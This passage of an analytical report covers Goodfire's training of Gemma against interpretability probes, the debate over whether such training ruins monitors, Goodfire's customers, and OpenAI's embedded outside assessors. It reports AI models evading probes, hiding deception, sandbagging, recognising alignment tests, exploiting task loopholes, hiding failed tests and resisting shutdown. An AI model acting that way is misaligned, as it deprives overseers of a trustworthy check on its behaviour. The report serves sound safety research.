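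The researchers compared the probes with Gemma's own ratings. They had the original Gemma write 256 repairs for each flagged claim. The repair that the probes scored highest dealt with the hallucination 34% of the time, compared with 22% for the repair that Gemma rated highest on a scale from 1 to 10. The activations apparently contain information that the model doesn't provide when asked for a rating. In an earlier version of the project, training Gemma on its own ratings made it hallucinate more.

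### Side effects of the training

Gemma made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so it didn't avoid false statements by saying less. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on the other nine standard tests changed by a point or less.

The full results also show that training made Gemma worse at keeping true claims when a probe wrongly flagged them. The original model kept more than a third of these claims, while the trained model kept practically none. The scoring rules never rewarded keeping a claim, so Gemma learned to give way whenever the system challenged it, rightly or wrongly. This does little harm while roughly 85% of the flags are correct, but it would do much more with a less accurate probe.

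In about 3% of answers, the repairs disrupted the text. When asked about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, Gemma first made a correct repair. It later wrote that it had never heard of the case, then alternated between discussing it and retracting what it had written.

Gemini also supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so a mistake that Gemini makes consistently would not show up in the grades. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to guard against this.

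### Whether the probes still worked

A model trained against a probe may learn to evade it, and McGrath cites this experiment as evidence that the problem is avoidable. That evidence is stronger for some probes than for others.

The probe that detects hallucinations caught 62% of them in the original Gemma and 61% in the trained one, which is reassuring for anyone who wants to keep using it as a monitor. But Prasad and colleagues point out that Gemma never received a reward for evading this probe. The result shows that a detector can keep working after training on something closely related, which is a milder test than the one critics have in mind.

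Training put the most pressure on the probes that graded repairs, because it rewarded Gemma for scoring well on them for 360 steps. The researchers then used these probes to choose among 32 repairs, reading activations from either the trained Gemma or the frozen copy. The chosen repairs dealt with 55% of the detected hallucinations in both cases, so the probes could still recognise a good repair in the model that had trained on their scores. According to McGrath, pushing the training further made Gemma incoherent before it made the probes unreliable.

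*Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the paper, calls this "only a first data point", which is fair because the result concerns one fairly small model and a fault that anyone can check on the web. If Gemma had learned to fool the probes, Gemini's searches would have revealed it. A developer who trained a model to be less deceptive could not run a similar search to find out whether the model had learned to fool the probes.

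### The critics' argument

The objection is older than Goodfire. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, quotes two statements of it in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz named the practice "The Most Forbidden Technique". Spelled out, the argument runs:

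- **Premise 1:** To know whether a powerful model is safe, people need a check that its training has not shaped.
- **Premise 2:** Optimising a model against a measure makes that measure less reliable.
- **Conclusion:** Training a model on interpretability may cost people the check.

The conclusion also depends on damage to the tool used in training spreading to the tools used for testing, an assumption that critics often leave unstated.

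Training against a detector worries people because it can make deception rarer and still let more deceptive models through. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 out of 100 models are deceptive and a detector catches 90% of those, so that one gets through. Training against the detector leaves only two deceptive models, but the detector now catches 40% of them, so 1.2 get through on average. Alarms drop from 9 to 0.8, so the developers would probably think the training had succeeded. If the detector still caught 80%, only 0.4 would get through and the training would have been worth it. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a post on LessWrong, makes this point in general terms, accepting Yudkowsky's warning but arguing that methods may differ enormously in how much misalignment they remove relative to the interpretability they destroy.

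The same calculation for Goodfire's experiment shows a small improvement. The detection probe missed 6.6 unsupported claims per answer from the original Gemma model and 6.2 from the trained one. Nobody has comparable figures for deception.

### The need for an independent check

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind questions whether interpretability yet provides much of a check that training could undermine. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026), he writes that he knows of no lie detector he trusts. Anthropic has only recently begun to mention interpretability in the reports it publishes with new models, and Nanda regards those uses as experimental and believes no safety decision depends on them. He hopes interpretability will become a dependable test but doesn't want the field to assume it will.

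That means damaging the tools would do less harm now, but it would still do harm later. Developers are likely to need a working test more in a few years than they do now, especially if models continue to write down less of their reasoning.

Nanda also thinks critics hold training with interpretability to a stricter standard than other kinds of training. All training optimises for some stand-in for good behaviour. Developers freely do this with a model's outputs, most avoid it with the chain of thought, and many safety researchers want to forbid it for activations. Nanda sees no reason in principle to draw the line at activations, and he thinks whether to do so depends on facts that nobody has established yet.

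I think the critics' best answer came from a commenter on the post, who argued that the order of the evidence matters. If training has shaped a model's outputs, an auditor can still read the chain of thought, and if training has shaped that too, the auditor can examine the activations. But once the model has been trained on its activations, the auditor has no deeper evidence to check, and an absence of warning signs could mean either a good model or a well-hidden fault.

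This matters much more for some faults than for others. An auditor can catch a hallucination by looking up the claim, but interpretability may be the only way to check for deception. Goodfire seems to make the same distinction. Its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, told The Cognitive Revolution that the company focuses on concrete, low-stakes problems that it can measure carefully, and would not currently recommend these techniques for making a model less deceptive.

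### Whether training ruins the measure

In some experiments, training against a detector weakened it. McGrath and Balsam accept this, and McGrath writes in the essay that naive versions of the technique have this problem. But the critics' slogan holds only if every such method weakens the detector, or at least every one a developer would find useful, and the Gemma result is evidence against that.

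A participant in the discussion of Nanda's post offered a more familiar counterexample. Many developers train chatbots with a reward model, a language model whose last layer feeds a simple scoring function. This is roughly a probe on the final activations, and using it doesn't seem to have seriously harmed interpretability. The comparison is good, though a reward model scores the quality of answers and isn't meant to detect what the chatbot is hiding.

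An accurate probe can still make a poor reward. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford, trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles. A simple probe classified the model's solutions as correct or incorrect almost perfectly, but adding it to the reward made the model's performance collapse. Good probes alone therefore don't explain Goodfire's success with Gemma, which also depends on details of its set-up.

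*training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to*, another LessWrong post, suggests that how bad it is to train on interpretability probes depends on how far a model can disguise the relevant features without harming its own thinking, and on how strongly training rewards it for having them. It treats hallucination as an easy case, because Gemma gains little from making things up. The post contrasts this with a system that avoids being shut down because staying on helps it achieve its other goals, which would be under much stronger pressure to keep the behaviour.

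Nanda's reasoning follows the same idea as McGrath's advice not to fight gradient descent, which generally finds the easiest way to do well on a task. If the model can do well by behaving as intended, the probe only has to be harder to fool than the intended behavior is to learn. But if fooling the probe is the only way to do well, the probe has to withstand all the optimization pressure of training. Nanda reports that this idea worked to some extent in his own research.

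Byrnes's defence is based on human compassion, which responds to what a person believes about a friend's suffering, even when the friend is far away. The brain's reward system therefore apparently responds to something like an internal belief. Most people don't learn to stop noticing suffering in order to feel better, and compassion doesn't fade with age. Byrnes concludes that some way of connecting internals to rewards could be safe, but agrees with the critics that many ways are not. The example shows that such a design is possible, but language models may have nothing resembling it.

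### Nanda's case for doing the research

Nanda doesn't know whether using internals to train frontier models would be good on balance. He claims that finding out is ordinary safety research, which he, fellows at Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR.AI have all done. Making a model safe means training it to do what people want in situations where good behaviour is hard to specify, and some of what people want is easier to specify in terms of the model's internals. Outputs don't show whether a model did the right thing for the right reason or only because it knew someone was watching.

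Of these methods, he worries most about retraining the probe as the model changes, for example every 100 steps. If the probe stays fixed, researchers can probably train a new one afterwards that still works. If they keep updating it, training may eventually produce a model that no probe can easily read. But updating the probe would probably make the technique more effective, so developers would be tempted to do it.

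One commenter didn't see why this should be worse. If a model has shifted its representations once and a new probe can still read them, training against the new probe seems to carry the same risk as before. Nanda replied that repeating the process puts far more pressure on "the property of being probeable". Neither cited an experiment, and Nanda says he doesn't know how fixed probes behave. Goodfire kept its probes fixed throughout, so the Gemma result can't settle the question either.

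Nanda also guesses that the harm to later audits depends on what the training is for. Using a probe to train a model to write tidier code, or to be polite by the standards of the user's culture, would probably do little harm. Using one to stop reward hacking might damage the ability to detect deception in general, because reward hacking and deception are closely related. If he is right, the uses with the most obvious safety benefit are also the riskiest for the held-out test, and may be the ones that most need studying.

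### Separate tools for training and testing

McGrath's main answer to the critics is to train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another, much as teachers don't reuse homework questions in the exam. The two jobs also have different requirements. Training tools have to use little compute because they run at every step, and sparse autoencoders would suit. A developer tests a model thoroughly only once before release, so it can use slower methods. McGrath suggests testing with activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, and with AI agents that investigate a model at length.

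Nanda questions the unstated assumption that damage spreads from one tool to another, and thinks it might well not. If simple probes break, more complex ones could still work, and a model that has learned to hide one concept may leave others detectable. Another participant suspected that, at least with reinforcement learning, a model that learned to escape one probe would escape many. The Gemma experiment doesn't test either view, because its probes never broke.

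McGrath sees another weakness in his proposal. Most successful interpretability tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts. If training led a model to represent something in a way that violated this assumption, all of those tools could miss it. He has more hope for activation oracles because they are flexible enough not to rely on the assumption. The concern is not only theoretical, since the recent argument over neurons and superposition shows that researchers don't yet agree on what their tools have in common. McGrath calls all such solutions hypothetical and writes that they would need extensive testing before being used in a frontier training run.

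### The burden of proof

The commenter who defended the held-out test worried less about research than about how companies would use it. A technique that appears to cure reward hacking would be valuable immediately, but proving that it had only hidden the problem might take years. Companies would assume the technique was harmless until someone showed otherwise. The commenter cited chain of thought as a precedent. Anthropic at first trained on it, and it took a paper from OpenAI to establish that doing so can teach a model to hide its intentions. The commenter called this "a completely unreasonable and inverted burden of proof", and thought it would be strange for someone to develop and sell such a technique and then act surprised when it was used this way.

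Nanda replied that the harm would be easy to show. Even if Goodfire never checked, someone else could, and he would probably assign the project to a junior researcher himself. But he would also want evidence that the damaged tool had been useful. People could easily see what they would lose by damaging the chain of thought, but he thinks activations have so far been useful mainly in probes that detect misuse.

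The critics' concern is hard to test. Showing that training has hidden a fault requires a detector that still works, and showing that the loss matters requires a detector that was already valuable. Researchers currently have neither for deception. Nanda may be right that the research is easy for faults such as hallucination, where the answer can be checked outside the model. For the faults that critics care about most, a company could apply the technique long before anyone could show what harm it had done.

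Nanda offered the reassurance that frontier labs would find it very inconvenient to build this into their training systems, and would do so only for a large gain. Others in the discussion disagreed, and one estimated that it would take labs a few days at most.

### McGrath's conditions for frontier models

In a LessWrong discussion that began in *themanxloiner's shortform* (themanxloiner, 2026), McGrath wrote that he would endorse using intentional design in a frontier training run only if there were "a strong solution to the train/test issue", the technique worked, and there were strong theoretical reasons to expect it to keep working. He doesn't propose using it on frontier models now. He added that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence.

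He was more specific in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, where his rule was "first, do no harm". He would not want to disrupt Anthropic's plan to use interpretability as a test. He said researchers should run serious auditing games, in which one team plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it, before anyone used intentional design at that level. The auditors would have to do at least as well on models trained with the technique as on models trained without it. Balsam went further and said there may be some faults, including deception, that nobody should ever use the technique on.

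An auditing game would be a better standard than a general promise to be careful, because it would measure what is in dispute. It would still leave some doubt, since a fault that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that a model develops by itself.

Balsam also argued that Goodfire has a commercial reason to protect the check. It sells probes that monitor models in use, and would destroy part of its business if it made models unreadable. That gives it a motive to preserve the probes its customers pay for, such as those for hallucinations and personal information, but a weaker motive to preserve a test for deception that nobody is buying yet.

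McGrath's conditions also bind only Goodfire. Balsam described the published account of the hallucination work as "a bit of a recipe", and any lab with the necessary processors can follow it without accepting those conditions or paying Goodfire.

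## Who the customers are, from the February 2026 dispute to the OpenAI talks

Goodfire's promises about frontier models matter most if frontier labs buy what it sells. In February 2026, safety researchers on LessWrong asked McGrath who the customers for intentional design would be, and he said the leading labs were unlikely to be among the main ones. By November, OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire and had signed an agreement for Goodfire's researchers to work inside OpenAI.

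### Ho's case for a company

Goodfire's founders were thinking about customers before they had a product. According to Contrary Research, Dan Balsam suggested to Eric Ho that start-ups were a promising place to do AI research. Ho (2023) then made the general case for safety companies in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, a post published on December 14, 2023. He argued that companies would attract different people and different funding, and that donations would not limit their growth. He did not think companies were inherently better than nonprofits or regulation, and warned that any one venture-backed company would probably fail.

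He expected the revenue to come from risk and compliance. He guessed, by comparison with finance and cybersecurity, that businesses would spend roughly 5–9% of their AI budgets on it. His ideas included software for testing language models, services that attack a model to find its weaknesses, audits, and monitoring of models in use.

Most of these products were for ordinary companies that use AI. Ho thought the frontier labs were a small market, though each lab might pay a lot, and that they were mainly interested in evaluations, labelled data and attacks on their models. He also expected audit companies to compete with nonprofits that work for free.

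*AI safety needs startups*, a later LessWrong post, supports Ho's conclusion but concedes that markets are terrible at pricing safety. It argues that the alternatives to companies lack the money, feedback and sales channels to get safety methods into wide use. Rakuten's privacy filter is a modest example, since a university group could have invented it but would have struggled to run it on every customer's message.

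### How customers change a company's research

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research replied to Ho, warning that a company that starts selling a product only to pay for safety research can drift from that purpose. When the product needs more staff to survive, the company moves researchers to it, and each move looks sensible at the time. By then some investors have joined for the product and some employees only want to ship it, so the company can't easily turn back.

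Hobbhahn's other example is a company that sets out to evaluate the most capable models because they are the most dangerous. It soon finds that few organisations build such models, while many businesses with weaker ones will pay well for evaluations of their own applications, so it moves to that less important work for the money. Hobbhahn thought safety work could be profitable, but only if the business model would still serve safety when times were hard and the investors understood the mission.

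Another commenter on *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* objected that this compares a company with a research group that doesn't need to worry about money. Few such groups exist, because safety research is short of funding. If nobody would otherwise do the work, a company that spends a third of its effort on safety is an improvement. But if its founders could have raised grants, the company has diverted two-thirds of their effort away from safety.

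Donors influence research too. *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*, a post by someone who runs a career advice service, argues that donors usually distort research less than customers do, because donors at least want to improve the world, while customers mostly want to solve their own immediate problems. It therefore recommends trying a nonprofit first.

A reader commenting on *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org* gave the best argument for having customers, which is that they quickly tell a company whether its product works. This matters most for services such as testing and auditing. Another reader replied that customers only report on their own problems, so the company gets better at making things that sell. Each seems right about different products. A customer can spot a home address that a filter missed in the text and complain, but may never find out that a probe for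 deception missed a deceptive model, and may even be pleased with the clean result.

Apollo later took a step in Ho's direction. *Don't default to nonprofit* reports that Apollo and Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, both began as nonprofits and then created for-profit companies to grow. The post comes from Manifund, a charitable funding platform, which sees revenue as a useful sign that an organisation is helping somebody. But Manifund also lists ways to make money while doing harm, such as benefiting customers at other people's expense. Goodfire's critics similarly fear that a developer will buy a better-behaved model while everyone else loses a way to check it.

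### The argument about frontier labs

The February exchange was in the LessWrong discussion where McGrath set out his conditions for using intentional design on frontier models. It began with a disagreement about how much the method mattered to Goodfire's business. One participant thought it was one of several research directions and not crucial to profits, and McGrath confirmed this. A critic replied that Goodfire's own essay put the method at the centre of the company's philosophy, and that people who had worked with Goodfire had described it as crucial to the sales pitch.

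The public evidence favours McGrath. None of Goodfire's known work for Rakuten or its scientific partners involved training a model against readings of its internals. Salespeople could still be telling customers something different in private, but the critic's informants were anonymous.

The critic then asked how Goodfire could promise not to work on self-improving superintelligence and still serve the leading AI companies, which openly aim to build it within a few years. McGrath called it "highly unlikely" that they would be among its primary customers. From a commercial point of view, he wrote, they are "terrible customers", and he gave these reasons:

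1. There are very few of them, and any of them would want exclusive use of a technique. Goodfire would be close to facing a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, so a deal would have to be enormous to be worthwhile.
2. A lab facing an enormous bill would have a strong reason to do the work itself, and interpretability is close to what labs are already good at.
3. A good technique would probably require major changes to a lab's training software. Goodfire could hardly help with those changes without revealing how the technique works, after which the lab would no longer need Goodfire.

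A hypothetical example shows how the first two reasons combine. Suppose four labs would each pay $30 million a year to share a technique. A lab that wanted it exclusively would have to offer more than the $120 million a year Goodfire could earn from all four. For that money, the lab could instead hire 100 researchers at $1 million each and have $20 million left over.

The critic answered that a lab would most likely start with a partnership or a product and then buy the company, which would avoid most of these problems. The purchase would give the lab exclusive use, the secrets and the staff. The critic added that building machine-learning companies to sell to frontier labs had worked well as a business model.

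The critic also doubted that the techniques would be hard to integrate, since a lab could reward a model for good readings of its internals entirely in post-training. Goodfire's own hallucination experiment, published that month, worked much like this. But this also supports McGrath's argument, because a lab has less reason to pay for a technique it can easily copy.

### Whether Goodfire needs the labs

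The critic still wanted to know how investors expected to make money if not from frontier training, where most of the money seemed to be. McGrath's comments don't describe a route to profit, but rough arithmetic gives an idea of what making a profit would take.

Investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion that month. If one in four investments of this kind succeeds and the others lose everything, the successful company has to reach four times its starting value, or $5 billion, for investors to break even across all four. If buyers value such a company at 20 times its yearly revenue, it would need $250 million in revenue a year. At the later list price of $1,000 a month, Silico would need nearly 21,000 paying users to bring in that much. Goodfire could instead sell 250 research projects a year at $1 million each, but it would need many more researchers.

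Goodfire doesn't strictly need frontier labs, since a large software company can find 21,000 users. But that is a lot for a specialised tool whose buyers must train or adapt their own models, and Goodfire could reach the same goal much faster with a few lab contracts. The critic was right to expect investors to be interested in such contracts.

Goodfire may already have had such customers. In 2025, Contrary Research wrote that Ember supported internal evaluations at "multiple frontier-model developers". The profile doesn't name them, and the description could refer to small trials or major contracts. Small trials would also be consistent with McGrath's answer, which concerned only primary customers.

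### Why McGrath would not rule them out

McGrath himself raised the question of why Goodfire didn't promise never to serve the leading labs. He wanted to be free to sell them tools that monitor a model in use, which he considered almost certainly harmless. He also mentioned techniques that might help alignment while making models only slightly more capable, such as ways to reduce hallucinations or to correct behaviour with feedback in ordinary language.

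His main reason was that a safe version of intentional design would be worthless if nobody used it on the models that matter. He admitted he had not worked out how it would come to be used on them.

Whether to sell to AI labs is a difficult question for any safety company. Hobbhahn feared that the market would pull such companies away from the most dangerous models, while Goodfire's critic feared that it would pull Goodfire towards them. A ban on lab customers would address the critic's worry but bring about what Hobbhahn feared. A narrower promise could have covered more of both concerns. For example, Goodfire could have agreed to sell monitoring to labs but withhold training methods until outside researchers had tested them. McGrath's conditions come close to this, but they leave Goodfire to judge whether a technique has passed.

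The critic welcomed McGrath's answers and came to view the company somewhat more favourably. They agreed that researchers should study whether using separate tools for training and testing would preserve a held-out test, but did not think Goodfire was the right organisation to do that research.

### Non-disparagement agreements

The critic also distrusted Goodfire because of its staff contracts. The critic said that the company had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, and that some of these agreements were secret. McGrath called the point fair, declined to discuss details, and said that Goodfire no longer had such clauses in its default paperwork. He accepted that the company would lose some trust for now and hoped its later conduct would earn it back.

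Removing a clause from the standard contract doesn't release people who signed the old one, and McGrath did not say whether Goodfire had released anyone. The company could also still ask for the clause in a particular case, such as a severance deal.

These agreements do more damage at a safety company than at most others. Outsiders can't see which experiments Goodfire leaves unpublished or how it describes intentional design to customers, and former employees are among the few people who could tell them. If some former employees are barred from criticising the company, their silence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. If the agreements are secret, outsiders also can't tell which former employees are bound by them.

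Goodfire could easily fix most of this by releasing everyone who has signed and announcing that it has done so. Separate confidentiality agreements would still protect its customers' data and its own methods.

### OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire

OpenAI's talks with Goodfire soon tested the critic's prediction about acquisitions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information reported that Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during that period, and that OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion. In a second article, The Information described the talks as being about "a possible acquisition or partnership".

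The price was at least four times Goodfire's valuation in February. If the sale had gone through at that price, the $150 million that investors put in that month would have been worth roughly $600 million or more in less than a year. Anthropic, another Goodfire investor, would have received part of the payment from its rival OpenAI.

According to Mowshowitz's (2026) account of the report in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in another way. The founders may have meant that they could do more for safety by working with many developers, that the company would soon be worth much more than $5 billion, or both. As directors of a public benefit corporation, they were legally free to refuse for either reason.

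On November 16, Seyfferth (2026) summarised for German readers a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire (*OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire für über 5 Mrd*). On the same day, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. Goodfire's role is to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, but was glad that OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability.

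### The February predictions nine months later

| Prediction in February | Position in late November |
|---|---|
| McGrath: leading labs are highly unlikely to be primary customers | In doubt. OpenAI is now a prominent partner, but what it pays, if anything, is not public |
| McGrath: a lab would want exclusivity, and the deal would have to be enormous | Largely right. OpenAI explored buying the whole company for more than $5 billion |
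| McGrath: a lab would have a strong reason to do without Goodfire | Not borne out so far. OpenAI has its own researchers but still wanted Goodfire's |
| The critic: a lab would become a partner or user first, then buy the company | Half right. OpenAI considered a purchase, but Goodfire refused and the partnership came afterwards |
| The critic: the money is in frontier training | Partly supported. The highest known price came from a frontier lab, but not clearly for a training technique |

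The critic predicted who would want Goodfire better than McGrath did, but McGrath was closer on what they would ask for. Neither foresaw the series of security failures that apparently made the matter urgent. Once an AI system has caused a breach, an explanation becomes valuable, and the company has already suffered the embarrassment that usually deters companies from an audit. If the breaches did prompt OpenAI's interest, demand for auditing may be stronger than it looked in February, though it would come after the harm.

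The partnership doesn't show that Goodfire has broken any promise. Helping a lab find faults in a training run is different from training the model on a probe's readings, and McGrath had said openly that he might sell monitoring to labs. But the people who receive Goodfire's findings also train the models, so keeping the two practices separate now depends partly on what OpenAI does with those findings.

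His promise about self-improving superintelligence has also become harder to interpret. Goodfire can say that it works on safety at a company trying to build such a system, not on building the system itself. Before there was any deal with OpenAI, the critic had asked where Goodfire would draw that line, and McGrath had answered that such customers were unlikely.

### Several customers or one owner

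Because Goodfire stayed independent, it can offer its services to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic and Google would be unlikely to let an OpenAI subsidiary examine the internals of an unreleased model. Independence also lets Goodfire's researchers learn from faults in several labs' models, as far as confidentiality allows, and makes its praise for a model more valuable to the developer. Anthropic's stake already weakens this advantage a little, since rivals may wonder what Anthropic could learn as a shareholder.

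So far, OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has publicly named Goodfire as an assessor of its models. A company with one very large customer can be formally independent but unable to risk a dispute with that customer. For example, if Goodfire earned $20 million a year from ordinary businesses and scientific partners and $30 million from one lab, that lab would provide 60% of its revenue. If two more labs signed similar contracts, each lab would provide 27%, and Goodfire would still have $80 million a year after losing one. Replacing one $30 million contract with Silico subscriptions would take 2,500 users at the list price.

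Labs can also turn to their own teams or to Goodfire's competitors. Contrary Research lists several smaller ones, including Tilde, which raised $8 million to build interpretability tools, and Wisent, whose software reads and edits a model's activations to keep its behaviour within limits. A lab that dislikes what Goodfire finds can let the contract lapse and hire someone else rather than censor the findings.

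Having more labs as customers would protect Goodfire from pressure by any one of them, but not from preferences they share. All of them would probably rather buy a method that improves their models than one that delays a release, and most would rather keep bad findings private. Income from hospitals, banks or drug companies would help more, because those customers want to know whether a model is reliable and don't lose a product launch if it isn't.

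Without revenue figures, outsiders can't tell how much Goodfire depends on the labs. Goodfire could publish the share of its income that comes from them without revealing the terms of any contract. Transluce publishes a similar figure for donations from lab employees.

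## Four outside assessors at OpenAI and their terms

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI named four embedded assessors, outside researchers who work inside the company with some access to non-public material. Two are Transluce and Goodfire. The others are Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, and METR, a nonprofit best known for measuring the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own.

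Transluce and Goodfire both have roots in interpretability, but they have different jobs at OpenAI. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI tests its own models and report to the public, without charging a fee. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults while models are still training, and will publish some of what it learns. Neither Goodfire nor OpenAI has said whether OpenAI is paying for this work, or how much.

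### Why assessors want to work inside a lab

Until recently, outsiders usually tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses too much. A model can do serious harm while only the company's employees are using it, for example by sabotaging its successor. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and a test of the model alone can't show this. Models may also recognise a test and change their behaviour.

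OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives two examples of what an evaluator can learn from material beyond the final score. In one, Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose by letting it know that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. Its good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of what it would do if it thought the stakes were real.

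In the other example, METR estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given level of reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person. Based on the raw results, the estimate was about 13 hours. METR's staff then read the successful attempts, found that the model had exploited loopholes in some of them, and lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

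Evaluators could do this much from outside because OpenAI had given METR and Apollo access to reasoning traces since GPT-5. An embedded assessor can also examine training data, earlier versions of a model and the company's own monitoring, and can ask the people who built them how to interpret them.

### The terms side by side

OpenAI set out what it wants from outside assessors in September. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's plan centres on safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity such as training a model or using it internally. A safety case consists of specific claims that evidence can test, and it must state its assumptions and any remaining risk. OpenAI wants assessors to ask whether the evidence holds up, whether its staff followed the conditions in the safety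 case, and whether its training methods reward deception.

The agreements with the four organisations divide up this work. In the table, a checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training.

| | Goodfire | Transluce | Apollo Research | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Public benefit corporation with venture investors | Nonprofit | Began as a nonprofit, then created a for-profit company | Nonprofit |
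| Payment | Undisclosed | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Any fee undisclosed; OpenAI provides computing | Undisclosed |
| Length | Undisclosed | Six weeks from early December | Four months | Undisclosed |
| Access | Model internals, using Goodfire's own platform; limits undisclosed | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, approved employees | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
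| Main audience | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI and the public | Undisclosed |
| Control of the report | Undisclosed | Transluce | Apollo, with limits on using what employees say | Undisclosed |
| Redactions | OpenAI's general principles allow requests | OpenAI may request them for non-public information; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI's general principles allow requests |
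| Escalation | OpenAI's common protocol | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee | OpenAI's common protocol | OpenAI's common protocol |

The common protocol also covers conflicts of interest, "cool off periods" and the time OpenAI gets before publication. According to Constantin, the September principles give a lab this time so that it can fix what the assessors found. The delay is sensible when a finding would help an attacker, but it also means the public may not hear of a fault until OpenAI can say it has fixed it.

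### What Transluce will do and what it can publish

Transluce is assessing OpenAI's tests more than its models. It wants to know how well the evaluations OpenAI runs after the main training detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Its staff will read the evaluations and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs. They could, for example, look for transcripts in which a model misled a user and count how many of them OpenAI's tests had flagged.

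Transluce is well suited to this kind of work because it investigates incidents involving AI agents, runs its own evaluations and builds open tools for other researchers. Its product Docent helps people analyse what an AI agent did during a task. The agreement lets Transluce use some of its own tools and evaluations on OpenAI's models, so it isn't limited to rerunning OpenAI's tests.

Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, as its independence policy requires. It accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although some of its donors work there. Donations from individual employees give OpenAI much less influence than a contract would, since the company can't withhold them if it dislikes a report.

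OpenAI controls Transluce's access. It approves the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more material during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. The two also intend to carry out a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027, but haven't settled the details. Transluce therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI even though neither pays the other.

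Transluce's main protection is the right to describe these limits. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can also say if redactions meaningfully affect those conclusions, so OpenAI can't easily hide that something important is missing, even when it redacts the evidence itself.

The restriction on internal-only models is more serious. Suppose OpenAI's tests miss 5 out of 100 deceptive transcripts from a released model and 30 out of 100 from an internal one. Transluce could publish only the first figure. A reader who took it as typical would not realize that the tests miss six times as many deceptive transcripts from the internal model. Apollo expects some of the worst risks to arise in internal models. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping unreleased products secret from competitors, but that interest mostly ends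 once it releases the model. Transluce does not say whether it could publish the results then.

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. Transluce can also take disagreements over access and redactions to this committee, directly if necessary. The committee has authority over OpenAI, but outsiders would have to trust its members to act on the report.

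### Helping a developer and informing the public

By contrast, OpenAI describes its own researchers as the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work on training runs. They will use the findings to make safety improvements. Goodfire will publish its share of findings only as the collaboration progresses.

Mowshowitz's remark that this looks like contract work fairly describes Goodfire's role. OpenAI's playbook defines an assessment as a judgement about whether evidence supports a claim or a conclusion about risk. Apollo's task fits this definition because OpenAI has listed the claims Apollo will judge, such as "Training did not incentivize subversion." But OpenAI's description of Goodfire's work includes no claim for Goodfire to judge.

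The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group of leading AI developers, says outside assessments can confirm safety claims, add independent methods, or supplement a company's own expertise. Goodfire mainly supplements OpenAI's expertise, and its work could make a model safer months before anyone finishes a public report. OpenAI's researchers would also notice quickly if Goodfire's explanations of a faulty training run were wrong, because the fixes based on them would fail.

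The difference shows in what happens to a finding. Suppose Goodfire sees, early in a training run, that one of the rewards is teaching the model to hide failed software tests. To help OpenAI, it would tell the researchers that day, and they would change the reward and carry on. The public would need to know other things:

- how long the reward had been in use
- whether any released model had trained on it
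- whether OpenAI's own monitors had noticed
- how many similar faults the researchers might have missed

Answering these questions does little to repair the run, so a team whose job is to repair it has little reason to work on them. Goodfire's debugging succeeds if the fault goes away, while a public assessment can succeed without any change to the model, as long as it gives outsiders a more accurate idea of how far they can trust OpenAI.

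The first kind of work can even weaken the second. If OpenAI's researchers adjusted training to improve Goodfire's readings, those readings would no longer serve as a held-out test. OpenAI's description is too general to show whether it would use the readings this way.

Goodfire is the only one of the four whose announced task is to analyse models' internals, and its findings go to OpenAI first. Transluce's founders co-wrote a major paper on reading neurons, but Transluce lists access only to models, chains of thought, tests and documents. It may also have permission to study activations with its own tools, though it doesn't mention this. As things stand, the public is more likely to see the assessors' findings about what models do and write than their findings about models' internals.

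### Apollo, METR and conversations with employees

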